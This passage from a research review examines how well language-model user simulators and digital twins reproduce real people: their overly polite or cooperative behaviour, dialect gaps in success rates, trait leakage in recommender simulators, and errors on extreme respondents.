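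When Gemini 3.1 Pro simulated a programmer, it rarely produced the terse, commanding messages that some real users send. Instead, it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom express. Most simulators also resembled one another, so testing an assistant with several of them may add little variety.

The divergence is a poor measure of whether a simulator includes rare users. If a simulator matched 99% of real users perfectly and never behaved like the other 1%, its divergence would be only 0.003 to 0.005, depending on the base of the logarithm. That is well below the 0.028 between two sets of real users. A simulator could therefore close the whole measured gap and still leave out everyone in a small group. The comparison also counts conversations rather than people.

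### Tests with real participants

Two studies replaced simulated users with real people in τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 participants on 165 tasks. It scored their similarity from 0 to 100, combining conversational behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

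The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave complete information at the start and quietly adjusted when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people more often objected. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. Even this index captures little of the variety among customers, because its behavioural part compares averages. On that part, a simulator in which every customer is polite half the time would match a population in which half are always polite and half never are.

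Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. They chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The level was the number of times, from zero to five, that an agent had succeeded in five attempts with simulated users. Participants from four countries then attempted some of these tasks with the same agent. The calibration error in the next table is the gap between success rates with real and simulated users, averaged across the levels of difficulty, in percentage points.

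| American participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English speakers | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English speakers | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, aged 55 or over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, aged 55 or over | 33.4% | 20.5 |

The simulated success rate averaged exactly 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That happens to be almost right for speakers of Standard American English, but it is 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed this gap between dialects, which remained significant after adjustments for age, education and experience with AI. The figure for the oldest group is less certain because it comes from only 22 people.

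Part of the calibration error comes from how the tasks were selected, not from simulation. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so tasks selected for having no successes will usually have a higher success rate when tried again, whoever the user is. This affects every group alike, so it does not explain the difference between dialects. Because the study compares known groups, it also cannot show how well simulation works for someone who writes like nobody else.

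### When heavy use changes taste

Simulators for recommender systems often give each artificial user a set of traits. One of them, activity, should determine only how long the user keeps browsing. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that activity also changes what the simulated user accepts. They raised the activity of low-activity users and kept their tastes the same. In one simulator, Agent4Rec, the average number of pages viewed on film data rose from 1.0 to 3.1, and the satisfaction score from 3.2 to 7.4. Even when nine out of ten recommendations were poor matches, satisfaction rose from 3.1 to 6.5.

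Real heavy users tend to be harder to please. On MovieLens, the rank correlation between activity and average rating was -0.37, so in about 68% of pairs of users, the more active one gave lower ratings. On Amazon's CD data, it was only -0.07. These correlations compare different people, so they don't show what would happen if one person browsed more, and heavy users may give lower ratings because they have already seen the films they like best. But the correlations don't suggest that heavy users enjoy poor recommendations.

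The leak matters because simulated heavy users produce much of the simulated data. A developer could conclude that a recommender serves heavy users well when the simulator has only made them less selective. To address this, Kim and colleagues use each person's history to calculate how closely a page usually matches their favourite categories, then tell the simulator whether the current page meets that standard. The simulated user leaves after two poor pages in a row. This reduced the problem, but the standard depends on categories, so a taste that no category describes would have no effect on it.

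### Longer records, fine-tuning and combined simulators

Longer records helped most in the German study. The table shows Qwen 3's results with reasoning on and the record given as a list of questions and answers.

| Record | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 38 demographic questions | 0.717 | 0.299 |
| Plus 182 other questions | 0.707 | 0.359 |
| Plus 364 | 0.735 | 0.468 |
| Plus 546 | 0.753 | 0.565 |
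| Plus 728 | 0.767 | 0.590 |

The gains came mainly on questions where people often don't give the most common answer, which is encouraging for simulating people with unusual answers. The gains were much smaller over the last 182 questions.

But more text does not always help. Zhang and Ma found that answers closely related to a personality trait predicted it almost as well as the full record. Peng and colleagues got similar results from a summary a tenth as long as the original. The form of a summary can matter a great deal for strong opinions. In the German data, one participant chose the lowest of six points, "does not apply at all", for a statement about becoming annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary said only that she does not get annoyed, which would also fit a much weaker answer. Giving the three models the original answers made all of them more accurate, though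 Qwen 3's average gain was small.

Giving a user simulator a person's history can make its choices more varied. Yoon, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, measured the variety of films that people mentioned in reviews. If their entropy figures are in bits, real people's choices were as varied as an even choice among about 6,250 films, compared with about 39 for GPT-4 given only a person's title and surname, and about 385 for GPT-4 given a sample of a real person's reviews. Newer models may do better, but larger models can also have stronger biases of their own. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, found that larger models in each family favoured critically acclaimed films more strongly.

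The evidence on fine-tuning is mixed. In the mega-study, neither a version of GPT-4.1 trained on Twin-2K-500 nor Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, did better than ordinary GPT-4.1. HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, almost matched the best simulator on Mehri and colleagues' coding test, with a divergence of 0.247. But it scored 46.9 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' customer-service index, the lowest of the four specialised models they tested. Training on one kind of conversation may not carry over to another, although the two studies also measured different things.

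Combining simulators helps when they behave differently. Mehri and colleagues chose at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation, which lowered the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Pairing the open model Gemma 4 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaved similarly, gave a worse result than Gemma 4 alone. A mixture can add behaviour that one model lacks, but it still leaves out any rare users that all its models leave out. Mixing models also gives a digital twin no new information about the person it simulates.

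### Scoring the most extreme respondents

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked each model to complete a personality questionnaire as each person. They then divided people into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter on each trait, and scored the simulations of people at the two ends separately.

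GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than the 0.68 from random draws based on a large reference population. Its average error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The typical person in this sample scored 4.25, so a model that described everyone as very open would have shown much the same pattern. Two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

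Any imperfect predictor does worse on people chosen for their extreme scores, so it is fairer to compare the same model with and without a person's posts, within the same group. In that comparison, the posts clearly helped at the ends of the scale in only a few cases, such as GPT-4's predictions for the least agreeable quarter of people. Giving the models more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models were older and mostly small, so current ones might extract more from the same text.

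In a sample of 125 people, the lowest quarter for openness is about 31 people, and someone in that group is not especially rare. Testing the most extreme 1% requires far more participants. Kinzinger and Hartmann used 500 of their 16,055 suitable people, which leaves five in the top 1% on any question. The full pool would contain about 160.

The test should include quantities such as spending, because rating scales stop at a highest answer. Accuracy relative to the range is a poor measure for such quantities. If spending runs from zero to one million euros, a twin that is wrong by 50,000 euros for everybody still scores 0.95. The mega-study left three outcomes out of its accuracy scores because they had no defined range.

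A more direct measure is the share of people in the real top 1% whose twins are also in the top 1% of twins. If the answers of people and their twins follow a joint normal distribution, this share would be about 3% at a correlation of 0.2, compared with 1% by chance. Even at 0.59, the highest correlation in the German study, it would be only about 18%.
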